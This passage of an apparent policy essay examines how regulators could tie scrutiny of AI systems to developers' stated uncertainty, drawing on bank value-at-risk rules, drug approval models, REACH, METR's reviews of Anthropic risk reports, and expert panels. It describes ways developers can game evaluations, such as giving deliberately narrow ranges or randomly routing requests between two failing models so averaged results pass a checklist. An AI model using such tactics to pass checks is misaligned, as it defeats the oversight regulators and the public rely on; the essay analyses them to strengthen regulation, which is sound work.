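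The penalty was a weaker deterrent for banks that had already triggered it. Banks face closer supervision once they have five breaches in a year. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over this line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. They already bore much of the burden of closer supervision, so they had less to lose by understating their risk again.

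Regulators would find it much harder to catch an AI developer understating its risk than to catch a bank doing so. If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and it understates its 99% value at risk by 20%, it should expect about eight breaches in a year of 250 trading days instead of two or three, which is enough to attract attention. An honest developer that makes four assessments a year, each with an upper bound that the outcome should exceed 1% of the time, would expect one breach every 25 years. If it understated the bound, regulators would see almost no difference in time to act.

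The separate design has the same problem. Value at risk sets the requirement, much as a best estimate would in an AI rule, and a developer can understate a best estimate too. But that means changing the main claim, which reviewers are likely to compare with test results. A range gets less attention, and reviewers can seldom prove that one is too narrow.

### Making developers prove that risk is low

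Requiring developers to produce good evidence before approval can remove the reward for sounding confident. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a legal argument for this requirement. In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Weeramantry reasoned that whoever threatens irreversible damage should bear the burden of proof, because that party may hold most of the information about the threat. The paper extends this reasoning to AI developers, who should understand their products' dangers before selling them.

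Whether the burden leads to more evidence depends on how high the approval standard is. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. Each result is public and changes their shared estimate of how likely the product is to be good. The firm stops its research when that estimate reaches the approval standard, or when it falls so low that more research isn't worth the cost.

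A simple calculation shows how the standard matters. Let q be the starting belief, S the approval standard and s the level at which the firm gives up. A rational belief can't be expected to drift in either direction, so the average of its two possible end points must equal q. The chance of approval is therefore

P = (q − s) / (S − s)

If q is 60%, the approval standard S is 95% and the firm gives up at an s of 40%, the chance of approval is 20/55, or 36%. Lowering the standard to 85% raises that chance to 44%. The lower standard also makes research a better investment, so the firm may persist through more bad news. If it gives up only at 30%, the chance of approval rises to 55%. However, 15% of approved products turn out to be bad under the lower standard, compared with 5% under the stricter one.

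Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator who can always ask for more evidence sets too high a standard, even from its own point of view, because it doesn't pay for the research. The firm expects this and gives up early. If the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, the firm does more research and both sides gain. American drug law moved roughly in this direction. A 1938 act led to the Food and Drug Administration's power to demand more data, and after 1962 the agency could set standards before trials began.

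A linked AI rule that requires more testing "until confidence is sufficient" resembles the open-ended regime. The model supports publishing a stopping point, but not necessarily a low one, since worse harm justifies a higher standard. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research or delay is expensive, society may do better if the firm decides when to stop testing and the evaluator can only accept or refuse. That result applies less to AI, because many of the people at risk from a system would have no chance to refuse it.

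The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, generally bars companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance a year unless they register it and supply safety data. Larger quantities require more data. A rule about missing data is harder to evade than a rule about confidence, because anyone with the file can see that a study is absent. Companies can still submit a weak study or argue that the test is unnecessary, so someone has to read the file. In 2020 the EU required its chemicals agency to check at least 20% of files in detail, up from 5%.

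Another proposal is to charge developers in a way that keeps out those with bad systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a license whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is 1 unit, and the license is worth 3 units if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If safe systems pass 80% of the time and dangerous ones 20%, developers of safe systems expect a license worth 2.4 units and enter, while developers of dangerous systems expect 0.6 units, less than the fee, and stay out.

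The scheme depends on developers knowing whether their systems are safe. A developer that gives its own system a 25% chance of being safe would still expect 1.05 units, so it would enter. A fee can deter a developer from hiding a danger it knows about, but if the developer knows no more than the regulator, someone still has to investigate.

### Taking the judgment away from the developer

If developers' reports of their own confidence are the problem, outsiders could judge that confidence instead. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report suggests that they can do this well. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the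 report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thus agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while making a separate, lower judgment of Anthropic's evidence. A rule that ties scrutiny to uncertainty needs that separate judgment.

The quality of an outside review is limited by the reviewers' access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The veto is still a problem because the public would not ordinarily learn that a company had blocked a review. The terms were better in one respect for the assessment METR published in November, because METR could disclose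 whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Outsiders can also have reasons to please the developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, notes in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give testers access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Jackson and colleagues report support among the 22 experts at their workshop for keeping auditors separate from firms that sell services to the same developer. They also suggest assigning evaluators to developers at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

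A regulator could test whoever supplies the ranges with seed questions, such as asking a developer's assessors to forecast the results of 20 tests that nobody has run yet, with a 90% range for each. If the results are independent, well-calibrated assessors would miss five or more only 4% of the time. Assessors whose ranges contain the truth only half the time would miss five or more over 99% of the time. The check is much weaker against mild overconfidence, because assessors whose ranges are right 80% of the time would miss five or more only 37% of the time.

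A strategic developer can easily get around seed questions by giving honest ranges for the forecasts that will be scored and a falsely narrow range for the catastrophic risk, which can't be scored. Seed questions are good at exposing assessors who don't know their own limits, but they do little to catch those who deliberately understate their uncertainty.

Disagreement between independent panels is harder to manipulate, because no single panel controls it. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that if risk models built on different assumptions give similar results, confidence should rise, and if they diverge, the divergence helps identify which assumptions matter. A regulator would have to allow for chance differences between panels. If experts' answers to a question have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the averages of two panels of nine drawn at random from the same pool would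 differ by more than 14 points about one time in 20. A trigger set at 5 points would therefore mostly pick up chance differences.

Two panels also need twice as many experts. Separate panels protect against a developer that picks agreeable experts, but both may miss the same problem if they rely on evidence the developer selected, because the developer can leave out an inconvenient test.

A checklist of evidence quality could replace the range. Reviewers might check whether outsiders repeated the key tests, whether anyone knows the tests' error rates, and whether the evidence concerns the current model or an older one. These are mostly facts that a reviewer can verify, and a developer can't change them by sounding more certain. Jackson and colleagues propose a related record that lists every assumption in a risk model with its evidence and a confidence level, so that analysts can see which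 assumptions new information has undermined.

Checklists can also be gamed when regulators can observe only a system's results, as Singh and colleagues prove. Suppose a model must score above 60 on each of two tasks. One model scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so both fail. A developer that sends each user's request to one of the two at random will average 70 on both tasks and pass, even though every answer comes from a model that would fail on its own. If the regulator rejects that pattern of results to prevent this, it will also reject an honest developer whose single model scores 70 on both.

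Singh and colleagues show that a rule can keep out every non-compliant developer and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. A checklist can violate this condition even when each of its items meets it. Inspectors who can see which model produced each answer could test the models separately, so the result also supports giving reviewers access to more than the outputs.

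### Evidence that other people can examine

All of these remedies leave the public relying on someone's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is too weak a basis for safety standards, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The science is young, there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of auditing those claims, and that outside investigators should produce much more evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can.

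Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to reproduce it, which competition and law make difficult in private. Independent scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Outsiders can use a company's test results to form their own range of estimates, but they can't check a bare statement that the company is "90% sure". This is compatible with the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for example by requiring independent risk assessments, because governments tend to invest too little in finding things out.

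Cotra concedes that limited staff and companies' trade secrets rule out complete openness. Even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, left out the prompts and code that the investigators used. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research with most of the key evidence redacted. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where evidence was missing, but they still had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

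Some secrecy is justified on safety grounds, since detailed attack scenarios could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore favor sharing general findings with the public and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also warn that a developer may stay silent about a danger it can't yet fix, for fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Legal protection for good-faith reports would reduce that fear. NASA runs a comparable reporting system for the American aviation industry because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator.

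A duty to publish could also discourage testing, because a developer can't be made to reveal results it never produced. Publication therefore works better alongside a burden of proof. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, all results are public, and the firm still does the research because it can't get approval otherwise.

### Too few reviewers and too much doubt

All these remedies need skilled people, and few are available. *The situation we are in* quotes METR's Beth Barnes describing METR and similar organizations as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. METR's *Updates* list four reviews of developers' risk reports between January and early November 2026, and every report was Anthropic's. At that rate, the 15 extra reviews in the invented example would take METR more than three years. Money is part of the problem but probably not the main part, since METR raised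 about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

Testers told Axios they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several of them may have to share one access point with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests before release. Realistic tests are also expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

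Requiring more reviews without adding reviewers can weaken scrutiny. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that if more companies must produce safety cases, regulators may have less time to evaluate each one and there may be too few qualified experts. Developers would then have less reason to prepare a good case. In the invented example, the linked design loses its advantage if shorter reviews miss more than 40% of dangerous systems, even when the ranges are honest and informative.

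A confidence trigger also does little to narrow down which systems to review if experts are unsure about almost all of them. Suppose 80 of the 85 unflagged systems have wide ranges, including all four dangerous ones. Reviewing all 80 would take 20 reviews for each dangerous system found, hardly better than the 21 for a random draw. A regulator with time for only 15 reviews would have to choose among the 80 on some other basis.

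Frontier models may already be close to this point. Anthropic can no longer use its quick biology tests to argue that a model is low-risk, and OpenAI has repeatedly been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, which makes the models hard to tell apart. A wide range for such a model reflects the state of the science more than the model itself.

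Instead of using a fixed trigger, a regulator could rank systems by their chance of being above the threshold, weighted by how much harm they could do, and review them in that order until reviewers run out of time. The ranking would still depend on honest estimates. Alternatively, the regulator could review every frontier model, so that developers couldn't avoid review by reporting a narrow range. This is feasible because few companies build such models, provided they give reviewers enough access and time. Government agencies and businesses use thousands of ordinary systems, which are too many to review, so the regulator would still need a trigger to decide which of those to examine.
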